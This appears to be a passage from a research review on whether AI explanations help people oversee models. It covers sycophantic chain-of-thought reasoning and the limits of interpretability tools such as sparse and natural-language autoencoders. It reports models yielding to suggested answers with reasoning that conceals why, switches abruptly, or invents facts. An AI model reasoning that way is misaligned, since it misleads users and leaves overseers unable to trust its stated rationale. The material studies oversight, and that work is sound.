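Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model did give in to a suggested answer, its reasoning could hide why. On questions with a right answer, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, it reached the suggested answer through a miscalculation or an invented fact. On questions of opinion, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested option. The length, vocabulary and grammar of the reasoning barely changed, so an overseer can't rely on style. An overseer could still catch many of these cases by checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning.

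Feng and colleagues describe such reasoning as deceptive, but their other measurements suggest that it may not be. In three open models, they used internal activity to estimate which answer the model favored as it reasoned. The model often came to favor the suggested answer more strongly as the reasoning went on. The bad reasoning may therefore have helped produce the wrong answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen. In that case, the rationale would be wrong but still a fairly faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

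### Explanations from inside the model

Some explanations describe a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own account. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into "features", each with a short label. Such explanations resemble the brain facts in the psychology experiments because they describe parts of the system that does the thinking. An overseer may mistake a label for a mechanism. Saying that a model flattered someone because its "flattery" feature was active is close to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", unless researchers also show what activates the feature and what changes without it.

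Karvonen and colleagues applied the prediction test to three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. Its score was the chance that it rated a random edit that changed the behaviour above a random one that didn't. Opus scored 0.814 with only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could also use one of the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the tools, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activity in sentences.

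The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Readers had to infer the causal link themselves and sometimes got it wrong. In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and entered "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

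The descriptions also made Opus more inclined to answer "no effect". With the autoencoder, it predicted an effect for 63% of the edits that had one, down from 73%, and for 19% of those that had none, down from 26%. These rates imply that its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while its criterion (c) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. Plausible rationales had the opposite effect on many model judges, making them more lenient.

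Internal features can still be informative. Guo and colleagues used their decision test to examine whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner would need. But the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, which stood in for a human judge, rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such tools work better when someone has trained an unusual trait into a model, because the trait shows up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation.

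These results don't cover every kind of internal explanation. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictors change the model's activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. A circuit explanation describes how a model's internal parts affect one another, so researchers can test it by switching off a part and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They should compare the result with that of switching off a random part of similar size. To test whether overseers understand the circuit or just trust its labels, they could also show some overseers the same circuit with shuffled labels, much as the hotel review study used random highlights.
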